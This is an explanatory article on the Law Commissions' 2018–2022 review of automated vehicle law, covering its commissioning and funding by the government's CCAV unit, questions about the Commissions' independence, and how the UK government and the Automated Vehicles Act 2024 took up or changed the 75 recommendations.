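# The Law Commissions' automated vehicles review and the UK government: commissioning, independence and response

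## Who asked for the review, who paid for it, and what did it produce?

On 26 January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published a joint report on automated vehicles (the 2022 report), with 75 recommendations for a new body of law on self-driving vehicles. They had worked on the subject for almost four years at the request of the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a UK government unit that makes policy on self-driving vehicles and also puts public money into developing them. CCAV therefore had an interest in getting these vehicles onto the road when it asked for the rules that would allow them there. The Commissions' work led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), which received royal assent on 20 May 2024. In *Driverless Vehicles*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the transport minister Lord Hendy (2026)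 described the Act as implementing the Commissions' recommendations.

### The bodies involved

Parliament set up both Commissions in 1965 to keep the law of their jurisdictions under review and recommend reform where needed. In a November 2018 press release, the Law Commission described them as "non-political, independent bodies". Neither can change the law. Ministers decide whether to take up a recommendation, and a parliament has to pass any legislation it requires.

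The two Law Commissions answer to different governments. The Lord Chancellor, who is also the UK's justice secretary, appoints the five Commissioners for England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice sponsors their organisation, which means it oversees the body and passes on its core budget. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2018-19* (2019) records that its staff are civil servants. About 65 people worked there in 2020.

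The Scottish Government funds the Scottish Law Commission. The Commission sends most of its reports to Scottish ministers, but it reports to UK ministers on subjects reserved to the UK Parliament, according to its *Annual Report 2018* (2019). Much of road traffic law is reserved, including the Road Traffic Act 1988. The Scottish Parliament controls the law on civil wrongs and on criminal offences outside the road traffic statutes. On this review, the Commission was therefore advising the UK government at least as much as the Scottish Government.

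Ministers created CCAV in July 2015 as a joint unit of the Department for Transport and the business department, to develop policy and run a programme of research and deployment. By the time the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their first consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), CCAV was putting £250 million into research and development projects, matched by industry. In a letter after the second reading of the bill for the 2024 Act (*AV Bill 2nd Reading Follow Up letter Lord Naseby*), a minister put the totals at £370 million from government through CCAV and about £230 million from industry, local government, universities and others, with more than 100 projects.

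Neither Commission reports to CCAV or the Department for Transport. CCAV was their client for this one project, and the two sides agreed the terms of reference (the written agreement on a review's scope) in advance. The report went before the UK and Scottish Parliaments.

### How the project began

The review grew out of the government's industrial strategy of November 2017, which set four "grand challenges". One was for the UK to lead the world in shaping the future of mobility. Automated vehicles were a key part of that ambition, and some of the legal work was already under way. The Department for Transport had issued a code of practice for road tests in 2015, and Parliament was considering an insurance bill that became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that Act, the insurer compensates the victim of a self-driving vehicle directly, and the victim does not have to prove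 fault.

The 2018 Act dealt only with civil liability. It left open who, if anyone, commits an offence when a car that is driving itself runs a red light. The Commissions also provisionally found a gap in the safety rules.

On 14 December 2017 the Lord Chancellor, David Lidington, approved the Law Commission's 13th Programme of Law Reform, which had been delayed for nearly six months by a general election. Its 14 projects included automated vehicles, surrogacy and residential leasehold. For a project to be included, the responsible department had to indicate a "serious intention" of taking reform forward, as the then chair, Sir David Bean, noted in the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2017-18* (2018). The government had therefore signalled an interest in legislating before the Commissions' lawyers began work, though this did not commit it to accepting their proposals.

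The Scottish Law Commission included self-driving vehicles in its own Tenth Programme, which it published in February 2018. Work started in March, as the Law Society of Scotland's *Commissions begin project on law around driverless vehicles* (2018) reported on the 6th. The Commissions have described CCAV's role in different ways. In the first consultation paper, CCAV "asked" for the review. By the second paper, it had "commissioned" the review, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Law Commissions looks to future with self-driving vehicles*. In May 2020, the Law Commission's *Responses to consultation show future for self-driving passenger vehicles* (2020) said that CCAV "sponsored" it.

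The stated purpose of the review also varied. In the first consultation paper, the Commissions named safety as their key objective, with a clear allocation of responsibility and the benefits of automation as secondary ones. The Scottish Law Commission wrote in its annual report for the same year that the project aimed to make the UK "a premier development location" for the technology. These aims are compatible, since a company deciding where to build may well prefer a country with clear safety law, but the second sounds much more like the industrial strategy.

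Neither Commission had been asked before to design law for circumstances that mostly did not yet exist. The Commissions saw that making rules too early could stifle innovation, while waiting too long could put people in danger. They decided to consult several times over three years and adjust as the technology developed.

### The money

Trudy Harrison, then a transport minister, welcomed the 2022 report and said that "the Department funded this independent report". The Law Commission quoted her in its press release the day the report was published, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*.

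Such payments were common by then. The Law Commission's core funding from the Ministry of Justice fell from £3.94 million in 2009-10 to £2.23 million in 2017-18, and the Commission made up the difference by charging other departments for projects, as Legal Futures reported in *Falling budget sparks Law Commission independence concern*. Phillip Golding, the Commission's chief executive, explained in its *Annual Report 2019-20* (2020) that the sponsoring department pays the "marginal cost". This presumably covers the extra staff and expenses that a project brings, but not a share of the Commissioners' salaries or the rent. Golding was discussing other projects, including hate crime and weddings, but he was describing a general practice.

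How much the Department for Transport paid is harder to establish. The Law Commission's published cost tables show that the whole organisation cost £4.48 million in 2017-18, £4.80 million in 2018-19 and £5.29 million in 2019-20. They break down spending by type, such as salaries, accommodation and travel, but not by project. A note in the tables says that departments contribute to the cost of some projects, but gives no names or amounts. The closest figure is from Golding, who said in 2018 that the Commission would receive about £1.8 million in project income, its highest ever, but that total covers all paying projects.

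The 2019-20 total works out at around £81,000 a head for about 65 people. A typical project team is often no more than three or four lawyers and researchers, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022). If the automated vehicles team was typical, it would have cost something like £250,000 to £325,000 a year, or about a million pounds over the life of the review. This is an estimate from averages, not a record of any payment, and a department that paid only the marginal cost would have paid less.

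It is less clear who paid for the Scottish Law Commission's work on the review. The Commission spent £1.47 million in 2018, £1.57 million in 2019 and £1.67 million in 2021. In its accounts for each of those years, it named the Scottish Government as its funder and mentioned one other source of income, Historic Environment Scotland, which paid to use part of its offices. It did not list CCAV as a source of funds in any of the three, yet it assigned a Commissioner, a project manager and at least one legal assistant to the review, at least for part of their time.

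The simplest reading is that the Scottish Government's ordinary funding covered those people, and that Harrison's remark is strictly true only of the work in London. It is also possible that money moved between the bodies without the accounts itemising it.

### Three consultations

The Commissions aimed to publish their final report by March 2021. They held three rounds of consultation on the way:

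| Paper | Main subject | Published | Closed | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safety, criminal and civil liability, road rules | 8 November 2018 | 18 February 2019 | 178 |
| Second | Passenger services and public transport | 16 October 2019 | 3 February 2020 | 109 |
| Third | A full regulatory framework | 18 December 2020 | 18 March 2021 | 117 |

The dates come from the Scottish Law Commission's project page, *Automated vehicles*. The Law Commission's page, *Automated Vehicles*, gives totals of 404 written responses and more than 350 meetings. The figure of 117 responses to the third paper is 404 minus the responses to the other two. The Law Commission's page also dates the second consultation to October 2020, which must be a mistake, because it dates the analysis of the responses to May 2020. The Law Commission's annual report for 2019-20 gives 16 October 2019, the same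 date as the Scottish page.

The Commissions asked 46 questions in the first paper, some about the legal framework and some about conduct on the road, such as whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement or break the speed limit, and whether it may edge forward through a crowd of pedestrians. The second paper covered vehicles that carry passengers without a human driver on board. In it, the Commissions suggested a single national licensing scheme for the companies that run these vehicles, and raised the issues of access for disabled people and road pricing. In the third paper, they drew the earlier answers together into one set of proposals, which included monitoring vehicles and their software updates throughout a vehicle's life.

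The timetable slipped early. At the start of 2019, the Scottish Law Commission expected the second paper in June, but it came out in October. The third came out in December 2020, and its consultation closed in March 2021, the month in which the Commissions had planned to publish their final report. In July 2021 they published a summary of the responses, a draft impact assessment, and an economic analysis prepared for them and CCAV. The final report came out in January 2022, ten months late.

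### What the Commissions recommended

The Commissions called for a new Automated Vehicles Act based on the distinction between features that only assist a driver and those that let the vehicle drive itself. The driver stays responsible throughout when using an assistance feature, such as adaptive cruise control, but someone else must be responsible when the vehicle drives itself. The Commissions' press release gives two examples of self-driving vehicles, a car that can drive itself on a motorway and a shuttle bus that can navigate a particular route.

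A car first goes through technical approval under existing schemes. In the second step, authorisation, a government agency decides whether the car may lawfully drive itself on British roads. The Scottish Law Commission summed up the standard as at least as safe as human drivers. The company that obtains the authorisation becomes the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) and is responsible for how the car behaves while driving itself. This company might be the manufacturer or a software firm, according to TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers*.

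When a woman in the driving seat switches on the self-driving feature on a motorway, she legally becomes a "user-in-charge" rather than a driver. Nobody can prosecute her if the car speeds, but she must still carry insurance, make sure that any children wear seat belts, and stay fit to take the wheel, for instance when the car reaches its exit.

The speeding itself falls under in-use regulation, meaning the monitoring and sanctions that apply after authorisation. A regulator works with the ASDE to prevent the fault from recurring, and can penalise the company.

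The shuttle also needs authorisation and an ASDE, but it has no user-in-charge, so everyone aboard is a passenger. A licensed company, the no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator, oversees the journey and can also face sanctions. Passenger services would also have to meet access requirements, especially for older and disabled people.

The Commissions also proposed new offences for marketing driver assistance as self-driving, and criminal liability for manufacturers and operators that misrepresent or withhold safety information. They wanted vehicles to retain data that could help settle civil claims. Much of the scheme dates from the first paper, which already used the term "user-in-charge" but called the ASDE an "automated driving system entity".

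The recommendations were not binding. The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments had to decide whether to accept them and legislate, and Harrison promised only to consider them fully and respond "in due course".

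## How independent were the Commissions of the department that paid them?

CCAV and the Department for Transport strongly influenced what the Commissions examined, but there is much less evidence that they decided the Commissions' conclusions. Matthew Jolley, a senior lawyer at the Law Commission writing in a personal capacity, says in *Independence and Implementation* (2019) that law reform bodies commonly work this way. He accepts that a government may request or veto a project, as long as the body reaches its own view of the law.

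### What the law protects

The Law Commissions Act 1965 does not mention independence, as Jolley points out, whereas New Zealand's equivalent requires its commission to "act independently". The British Act protects the Law Commission indirectly. It creates a body that is separate from any ministry and that only Parliament can abolish. The chair must be a senior judge, and the other four Commissioners must be judges, practising lawyers or legal academics. The Commissioners are not civil servants, so, unlike their staff, they have no duty to serve the government of the day.

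Under the same Act, the Law Commission can work on a subject only if the Lord Chancellor has approved it as part of a programme or a minister has referred it. Ministers can therefore block a project, but they cannot force the Commission to take one on.

Agreement and custom govern much of the rest of the relationship. The Ministry of Justice (2015) set out its dealings with the Law Commission in a framework document that is not legally binding. A 2010 protocol between the Lord Chancellor and the Commission has more weight, because a section added to the 1965 Act, *Protocol about the Law Commission's work*, obliges ministers and the Commission to "have regard" to it.

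This protocol requires a minister to show a "serious intention" of reform. The department must also supply staff to liaise with the Commission throughout, normally a policy lead, a lawyer and an economist, according to the Law Commission's *Eleventh Programme of Law Reform* (2011). The Commission has to consider whether project funding is available. After it reports, the minister must give an interim reply within six months and a final one within a year, according to the Law Commission's website. For the 2022 report, those deadlines were 26 July 2022 and 26 January 2023, and the August 2022 response came between them.

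The Commission accepted these terms because governments were ignoring more of its work. The legal scholar Shona Wilson Stark calculated that they implemented 96% of its reports from 1965 to 1974, but only 50% of those from 2005 to 2014. Even so, Sir James Munby, who chaired the Commission in 2011, said the protocol raised "questions that go to the soul of the Law Commission". Stark argued that too much emphasis on quick implementation threatened its independence.

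Jolley thinks the rule on ministerial support is a useful filter, but that it can do harm. In 2011, for example, the Lord Chancellor declined to support a project on sentencing law. The Commission got the project into its next programme, and by 2019 a bill based on the work was before Parliament. The automated vehicles review was unlikely to be vetoed in this way, since the department with the power to block it had asked for it.

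The 2009 Act provided for the protocol and requires the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament on what has become of the Law Commission's recommendations, but it does not cover Scotland. The Scottish Law Commission had a different kind of protection on this project, because the two Commissions issued their report jointly. Anyone who wanted to steer the report would have had to persuade both, and the Scottish Law Commission's accounts show no money from CCAV.

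### The argument over paid projects

Jolley cites figures that Sir David Bean, then the Law Commission's chair, gave to the House of Commons Justice Committee in July 2018. The Commission's income from departments' projects was £200,000 in 2010 and was forecast to be £1.8 million in 2018-19. That forecast was more than a third of what the Commission went on to spend that year. Bean expected core funding to fall to £1.9 million in 2019-20, 54% below its 2010 level.

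In the same month a peer asked the government how far lower funding had damaged the quality of the Commission's reports. Lord Keen of Elie, answering for the government, said he was not aware of any decline. According to Hansard's *Tuesday 10th July 2018* (2018), he also said that core funding for 2019 would exceed the Commission's running costs. This is hard to reconcile with Bean's figures, unless Keen left out the salaries of most of the lawyers.

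The Ministry of Justice published its Tailored Review of the Commission on 7 February 2019. The Law Commission (2019) announced it under a headline about the government commending the Commission's work. But the review also disclosed that the ministry had intended the funding cuts both to save money and to steer the Commission towards reforms that ministers were likely to implement. The ministry had expected departments to pay only for reforms they supported, and a Commission in need of income to concentrate on those.

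Some of the people the reviewers interviewed thought the arrangement had compromised the Commission's independence, or at least looked as if it had. There was also a perception that it drew the Commission away from the most important projects and "towards those which are the most able to pay".

The Commission had itself suggested that the funding model might compromise its independence. Jolley reports a concern that the model could harm the Commission's freedom to choose projects on their merits far more than the protocol could. A body short of money may take on work it would otherwise have declined, and it has less time for subjects that no department will pay for. Jolley also doubts that funding a project makes a department more committed to it. Another department funded a project on the finances of separating cohabitants between 2005 and 2007, and more than a decade later the government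 had still not given a final response.

The Law Commission's funding system changed while the automated vehicles review was under way. In September 2020 the Commission and the Lord Chancellor signed a memorandum (Law Commission, 2020) under which the Ministry of Justice would provide the Commission's whole operating budget, set at £4.4 million for 2021-22. Sir Nicholas Green, Bean's successor, told a House of Commons committee that this reorganised the funding but did not increase it. The Law Commission said in its 2020-21 annual report that it could now concentrate on law reform "rather than chasing funding".

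Departments still paid, however. The ministry would now recover the marginal cost of a project from the department concerned, and the Commission undertook to try to recover between 20% and 33% of its overall costs in this way. On a budget of £4.4 million, that is roughly £0.9 million to £1.5 million a year. Under the memorandum, a lack of funding should not keep a worthwhile project out of a programme, but the Commission may pause another department's unfunded project in favour of a more urgent one for the Ministry of Justice. Paying therefore still gave a department some protection against having its project paused.

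By then the review had been running for about 30 of its 46 months. It was the kind of project the old system favoured, a ministerial priority in a department with money to spend. There were also reasons besides the fee to take it on. The 2020 memorandum includes "cutting-edge projects" on new technology in a balanced programme, and there was a real gap in the law. The funding system may well explain why self-driving vehicles got a large team's attention for almost four years while less fashionable subjects waited, but it is weaker evidence about what the team wrote.

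### What the department settled in advance

In paragraph 1.10 of their first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission said that they work "independently under terms of reference agreed in advance". An appendix to the same paper describes the terms as "given by" the department. Both statements can be true, but the terms read like the work of a department with a policy to deliver. They include a request for "a modern and robust package of reforms promoting automated vehicles" and the statement that "CCAV's aims will inform the Law Commission's review". They then list the Law Commission's independence as one of the reasons for choosing it.

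The department addressed the terms to the Law Commission alone. The terms mention the Scottish Law Commission only at the end, as an intended partner "if practicable".

The Commissions wrote in paragraph 1.18 that they had "not been tasked with determining whether vehicle automation is a desirable policy". As a body of lawyers, the Law Commission tends to avoid subjects that depend mainly on political judgement, and most people would expect elected ministers to decide this one. But the limit meant that someone who thought automation was a mistake could take part in three consultations without being asked about that view. The terms also left out automation's effect on the workforce, which is a large part of the case against it.

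Other limits turned out to be looser than they looked. The terms put three areas "predominantly outside scope", mainly because other parts of government were dealing with them, and the Commissions made some use of the word "predominantly":

| Subject | Place in the terms of reference | What the Commissions did |
|---|---|---|
| Goods transport | Outside the focus, which was on passenger transport | Invited comments from the freight industry in 2018; by 2021, counted vehicles carrying only freight among those with no user-in-charge |
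| Theft and cybersecurity | Predominantly outside | Reviewed the hacking offences in 2018; later made a recommendation on cybersecurity (number 33) |
| Data protection and privacy | Predominantly outside | Consulted on location data and on how companies would meet their data protection duties |
| Land use | Predominantly outside | Undertook to follow developments |
| Ethics of driving decisions | Set out the choices, without judging which outcomes are desirable | Asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they put on human lives |
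| Product liability | Inside | Asked for a review of the law (recommendation 71) |

The Commissions also widened the technical definition they had been given. Their terms of reference defined an automated vehicle as one at level 4 or above on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of 0 to 5. A level 4 vehicle does not need a human standing by to take over. A level 3 vehicle drives itself, but the person in the driving seat must respond to a request to take over. The Commissions' definition of self-driving could include level 3 vehicles, provided that the request was clear and gave the person enough time to respond.

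CCAV also had a say in the timetable. The Commissions agreed a review point with it for March 2019, a month after the first consultation closed, and planned to publish a work programme in April. The Law Commission's 2011 programme had let either side end two earlier projects, on charity law and conservation covenants, at their review points, in which case the Commission would publish only an account of its conclusions. The 2018 paper mentions no such option for automated vehicles, but CCAV could still object at the review point, a year into the work, when the Commissions had published their provisional ideas and had yet to settle most of their programme.

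### Working side by side

Under the terms, the Law Commission would be "working closely" with CCAV on its proposals. CCAV was also funding the industry's research, so the officials who discussed the rules with the Commissions worked for a unit with a stake in the companies' success. The Commissions also heard directly from many of those companies. In the first paper they thanked Tesla, Volvo, Nvidia and the British start-ups FiveAI and Oxbotica for their help, along with the road safety charity Brake, the trade union Unite and the National Federation of the Blind.

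Industry's share of written responses grew as the questions became more technical. Manufacturers, developers and fleet operators sent 20% of the responses to the third paper, up from 15% and 16% in the earlier rounds. Individuals sent 8%, down from 17% in the first round. Safety and road user groups sent 9%.

The closest link was CAVPASS, the government's safety and security assurance programme for self-driving vehicles. The government launched it in 2019 in response to the first consultation, and its team included Law Commission staff. It is unclear whether they were seconded or took part from their own offices. In either case, the Law Commission was helping the government build part of a system while still consulting the public on what that system should be.

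In July 2021 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explained that many of their proposals depended on detailed technical specifications, such as which traffic situations to include in a test database, how to measure bad driving and what data a vehicle should record. The government was doing this work through CAVPASS, and the Commissions said they would take it into account in their final recommendations. Lawyers could hardly have done it alone, but the arrangement left some of the decisions that matter most for safety with the department sponsoring the review.

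The government and the Commissions stayed in contact after the final report. In its August 2022 response, the government said that several of its changes to the recommendations followed discussion with the Commissions. The final report was already public by then, so readers could compare it with the response and see what the government had changed.

### Whose conclusions were they?

Outsiders could check much of the Commissions' reasoning. The Commissions published the responses to the third paper in July 2021, and a full analysis, with quotations, alongside the final report in 2022. They also publicly revised a proposal that respondents had criticised. The third paper had proposed that a user-in-charge could be someone outside the vehicle but "in direct sight" of it. Many respondents found this confusing and said that it matched no vehicle under development. In the final report, the user-in-charge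 is the person in the driving seat.

The Commissions also said they would reconsider a defence for drivers who take over from a self-driving system and commit an offence that the system caused. Their first version required the driver to show that a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence, which respondents thought was too hard to satisfy. These changes are good evidence that the Commissions listened to respondents, but they don't show that the Commissions would have defied CCAV, because CCAV had no obvious reason to object to either change.

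The Commissions' independence is harder to judge from their treatment of requests to take over. Some respondents wanted a vehicle to count as self-driving only if it could reach a safe place when the person in the driving seat failed to respond to such a request. That test would probably have ruled out automated lane keeping systems, an early form of motorway self-driving. Under international rules, these systems give at least ten seconds' warning and then come to a slow stop in their lane with their hazard lights on. Ruling them out would have been awkward for a government that wanted early deployment.

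The Commissions rejected the strict test. They said there was little agreement on what a safe stop on a motorway was, and that they were not well placed to say how long the warning should be. They had argued the point openly, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), their analysis of the responses, records that 50 of the 84 people and organisations who answered the question agreed with the overall approach. Six opposed it outright, and many of the others had reservations. The decision suited the sponsor and also matched the majority view, so it does not show which of them influenced the Commissions.

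The third paper also treated the overall safety threshold as "a political rather than technical decision". The Commissions proposed that the Secretary of State should set it, with advice from a specialist regulator. Most respondents supported this, although many stressed the need for consistent decisions, and the Commissions agreed that a minister's freedom to depart from the regulator's advice needed more thought. The proposal gave the sponsoring department's minister a great deal of power. It was also consistent with the Law Commission's long-standing reluctance to make political choices, and it meant voters could hold a minister responsible for the decision.

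Recommendations 33 and 71 are better evidence of an independent answer. Recommendation 33 dealt with cybersecurity, which the terms had mostly reserved for others. Recommendation 71 dealt with product liability, which was clearly within the terms, but it gave the government a large and unwelcome task. Product liability law decides when a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product, and it applies to far more than cars. A sponsor that wanted only a quick route to deployment would have had little reason to ask for such a recommendation.

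The terms of reference contain evidence, in the department's own words, that CCAV influenced what the Commissions were asked. No comparable evidence has come to light that it influenced what they recommended, such as a draft recommendation they dropped because CCAV objected. Private pressure can't be ruled out, since it would leave few traces in published papers.

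## Which recommendations did the government accept or change in August 2022?

The government accepted most of the Commissions' scheme and changed a small part of it. It replied on 19 August 2022 in a policy paper, *Connected and automated mobility 2025* (the August 2022 response), which also set out a plan for the industry. The transport and business secretaries presented the paper jointly and announced £100 million of new research and development funding in its foreword.

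### Counting the answers

It is impossible to say exactly how many of the 75 recommendations the government accepted, because its response "does not take each recommendation individually", as it explained in Annex D. The Department for Transport's *Annex C* (2022) reprints all 75. In Annex D, the government commented on only some of them. It named 27 by number, and another 23 are recognisable from the subject, such as passenger permits. The other 25 received no specific comment in that annex.

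| Government's answer | Recommendations | Main subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly accepted | 1, 4–11, 18, 19, 22, 25, 32, 33, 39, 44, 45, 47, 48, 50, 62, 64, 65, 67–70, 72, 75 | New Act, approval and authorisation, user-in-charge, operator licensing, offences for withholding safety information | 30 |
| Accepted with changes | 13, 21, 34, 35, 61, 63, 66 | ASDE duties, traffic infractions, marketing, passenger permits, accessibility panel, tampering | 7 |
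| Left to consultation or further work | 12, 15–17, 20, 23, 30, 31, 37, 38, 71, 73, 74 | Fitness to be an ASDE, safety cases, appeals, data, product liability | 13 |
| No specific comment | 2, 3, 14, 24, 26–29, 36, 40–43, 46, 49, 51–60 | Types of sanction, fitness of users-in-charge, details of operator licences | 25 |

The totals depend on some judgement calls. Recommendations 33 (cybersecurity) and 75 (the code of practice on data) are in the first row because the government backed both ideas and put off the detail, but they could as easily go in the third. Counting only recommendations that the government both named by number and backed would give 14 acceptances instead of 30.

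The government supported all the recommendations on wrongful interference as a group. These included recommendation 67, which would extend the offence of taking a vehicle without authority to all motor vehicles. But the government then said that tampering was the only wrongful interference offence it would extend beyond self-driving vehicles, which seems inconsistent with recommendation 67.

Some of the 25 recommendations without a comment became law almost as the Commissions wrote them. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows search warrants (29) and makes it an offence to use a self-driving vehicle in an obviously dangerous state (46). Others changed without any announcement. The Commissions wanted a defence for companies that had taken every reasonable precaution against misleading British drivers, but only for marketing done from abroad (36). Section 79 gives that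 defence to companies in Britain too, for claims that might confuse drivers. The Commissions also proposed a defence for drivers in Scotland who fall suddenly ill and cannot take over when prompted (49), but the Act's chapter on users-in-charge does not contain one.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) state in one place that the Act "implements the recommendations" and in another, more accurately, that it "largely reflects" them.

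### What the government accepted

The Commissions' first recommendation was a new Act with uniform rules across Great Britain. The government agreed, though at the time it planned to put the rules in a wider Transport Bill.

It also accepted the two-stage route onto the road, technical approval followed by authorisation. For the second stage it planned to build on a "monitoring test" that it had developed for automated lane keeping systems. A vehicle would have to:

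- follow the traffic rules
- avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver would have been able to prevent
- show reasonable consideration for everyone else on the road
- stay out of situations in which it would cause a crash
- recognise when it was outside the conditions it was built for

Parliament enacted a shorter test in section 1, which requires a vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

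The government "strongly" supported the user-in-charge role, including the principle that the ASDE is responsible for the driving. It had already changed the rules to let a user-in-charge watch something unrelated to driving on the car's built-in display, but not use a handheld phone. The Commissions wanted to make it an offence to watch a screen that did not cut out when the car asked the person to take over. The government said only that it expected screens to cut out.

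Part of the immunity covers a driver who takes control after the car has already created a danger. In Annex D, the government promised protection where a careful and competent driver could not have avoided a collision. This was close to the test respondents to the third consultation had criticised as too hard to satisfy. Parliament followed the more lenient wording of the 2022 report. Under section 47, the driver commits no offence for something the car caused, unless the driver's own conduct after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

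The government accepted operator licensing for vehicles with no user-in-charge, and section 12 gives ministers the power to set it up. It becomes an offence to use a vehicle on the road without either a person in position to control it or a licensed operator overseeing it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

The government also agreed to the offences for withholding or falsifying safety information (65), reasoning that companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. These offences are now in sections 24 to 27. The company, its senior managers and the person it nominates to answer for its information can all be liable. The government expected very few prosecutions.

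### Wider duties and narrower permissions

The government said it had discussed four of its changes with the Commissions: the ASDE's duties, conditions on authorisation, traffic infractions and marketing. It did not mention any such discussion about tampering, passenger permits or the accessibility panel.

In recommendation 13, the Commissions proposed three continuing duties for an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). It should disclose information when required, co-operate with regulators and collision investigators, and make sure its vehicles drive safely and by the rules throughout their lives. The government thought the duties were broader and listed nine. Its additions included cybersecurity, keeping the safety case up to date, communicating with users and owners, and collecting data for insurance claims.

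The government's longer list of duties mostly gathered obligations that the Commissions had covered in separate recommendations, and assigned them to the company. Information for users was in recommendation 23, cybersecurity in 33 and insurance data in 73. The Commissions had also presented their own three duties as examples.

The government said it would specify the final list of duties when it took the legislation to Parliament, but the Act has no such list. Section 6 requires ministers to make the ASDE generally responsible for ensuring the vehicle still passes the self-driving test. They must also aim to ensure that the company is reputable, financially sound and competent. Most of the remaining duties depend on regulations, so a company thinking of applying could not learn from the Act alone what it would have to do.

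The government also thought the Commissions could have been clearer about conditions on authorisation. It gave the example of a company that can show its car drives itself safely by day but lacks the evidence for night-time. The government thought refusing authorisation altogether would limit innovation, and it wanted the regulator to be able to authorise the car but bar it from driving itself at night.

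The Commissions had probably assumed something similar, since recommendation 50 refers to authorising a feature for a particular set of operating conditions. The Act makes the power explicit. Section 4 requires an authorisation to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, and section 5 allows further conditions. If the company later produces good evidence about night driving, the minister can widen the authorisation.

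A daytime-only permission is safe only if the car can reliably tell when the light has become too poor, which is presumably why the last item in the monitoring test matters. Under section 48, a user-in-charge loses the immunity if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the car drives itself at night, but keeps it if the car does so because of a fault.

### A car in the bus lane

In its August 2022 response, the government gave the example of a car that unlawfully enters a bus lane while driving itself. It said that the people in the car would not be responsible and that the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) could face sanctions. It was less straightforward what the regulator would have to prove against the company.

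Under recommendation 21, the regulator would impose sanctions "if the infraction has been caused by" the self-driving feature. The company might reply that worn road markings had misled the cameras, that the council had published the wrong hours, or that a van had forced the car across. Any of these could be true, and checking might take months of work on the company's software.

The government doubted that anyone could always establish the cause, "certainly in the early days", and feared that it would often be unable to penalise companies that broke the rules. It proposed allowing sanctions whenever there was evidence that the vehicle had been driving itself, which insurers would need to establish anyway.

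Parliament adopted the government's position. Under section 44, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, with its self-driving feature engaged, it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, or that would bring a penalty charge. In the bus lane example, the regulator needs evidence that the car was in the lane and that the feature was on. If an offence also depends on the driver's state of mind, the regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about what the imaginary driver was thinking.

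The minister can then order the ASDE to take steps to prevent a repeat (section 34) or fine it (section 36). If the car held up a bus, the minister can also order the ASDE to make amends to road users for the inconvenience or annoyance (section 35). The infraction is also a ground for changing, suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. These powers cover most of the sanctions in recommendation 24, but the Act has no separate power to recommend a restorative conference, which the Commissions had included.

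This change was tougher on the industry than the Commissions' version, and a company could fairly object that it might be penalised for something it could not have prevented. The government was not entirely consistent on this point, since elsewhere in Annex D it justified sanctions by evidence of "a lack of due diligence" that had led to an incident.

The Act makes all these powers optional, so the minister could take no action if a van really did force the car across. Section 39 requires arrangements for inquiring into the causes of incidents and deciding whether to act.

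Cause is still decisive in one situation. The minister cannot fine the ASDE or issue it with an order for an infraction if the vehicle was travelling without a user-in-charge and its licensed operator wholly caused that infraction by breaking the licensing rules. The operator can face sanctions instead.

### Marketing and tampering

The Commissions proposed two marketing offences. Recommendation 34 would ban terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for unauthorised technology. Recommendation 35 would ban marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether they need to watch the road. The government supported both but wanted to exempt dealings between businesses. A software firm could then sell its system to a carmaker as self-driving before any vehicle using it had been authorised. The government reasoned that a business that will not use the vehicle is not at risk of using it unsafely.

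Sections 78 and 79 put this into law by limiting the offences to communications directed at end-users. The exception doesn't cover all communications between businesses, because section 81 defines an end-user as anyone who uses the vehicle on the road, except for commercial purposes connected with developing, making or supplying it. A delivery company that buys vans to carry parcels is therefore an end-user, and a dealer who wrongly tells it that the vans drive themselves could commit an offence.

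Claims made within the trade can also reach the public, for example when a developer posts a promotional video online. Section 81 covers at least some of these cases, because a communication counts as directed at end-users if its audience is likely to include them. Recommendation 34 listed the banned words, but the Act leaves ministers to specify them in regulations.

The government went further on tampering than the Commissions had recommended. The Road Traffic Act 1988 already makes it an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brakes or other mechanism. Recommendation 66 was to clarify that this offence covers the sensors and software of automated vehicles. The government said its version would apply more broadly, but gave no reason in Annex D. The Department for Transport later explained in its notes that earlier law had not adequately reflected how far automated vehicles would depend on software.

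Section 55 extends the offence to equipment that allows or helps something other than a person in the vehicle to control its motion, and to that equipment's software. The vehicle does not have to be authorised as self-driving, so the section seems to cover the lane-keeping system in an ordinary car. There is a good case for this, because disabling such a system could cause a crash even if the car cannot drive itself. Section 56 extends the offence of fitting unsuitable parts to software.

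### Passenger permits and the accessibility panel

The Commissions recommended "interim" permits for passenger services without a driver (61). A company with a permit would not have to comply with taxi, private hire or bus licensing law, which assumes there is a driver. The government agreed that a special scheme made sense while the technology was new, and that it should learn more before changing passenger licensing generally. It dropped the word "interim" without fully explaining why.

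Each permit still lasts for a fixed period under section 82, so removing "interim" affects the scheme more than the individual permit. The word had implied that the exemption from taxi law would end at some point, and without it the exemption could more easily become permanent.

The government also opened the scheme to trials of services meant to run eventually without a driver. Section 82 therefore covers vehicles on trial as well as those already designed to drive themselves, so a company can seek permission to carry passengers while it is still developing its vehicle.

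The law keeps recommendation 61's requirement for local consent but adds a time limit. The minister cannot permit a taxi-like service without the agreement of each local licensing authority. If an authority does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed.

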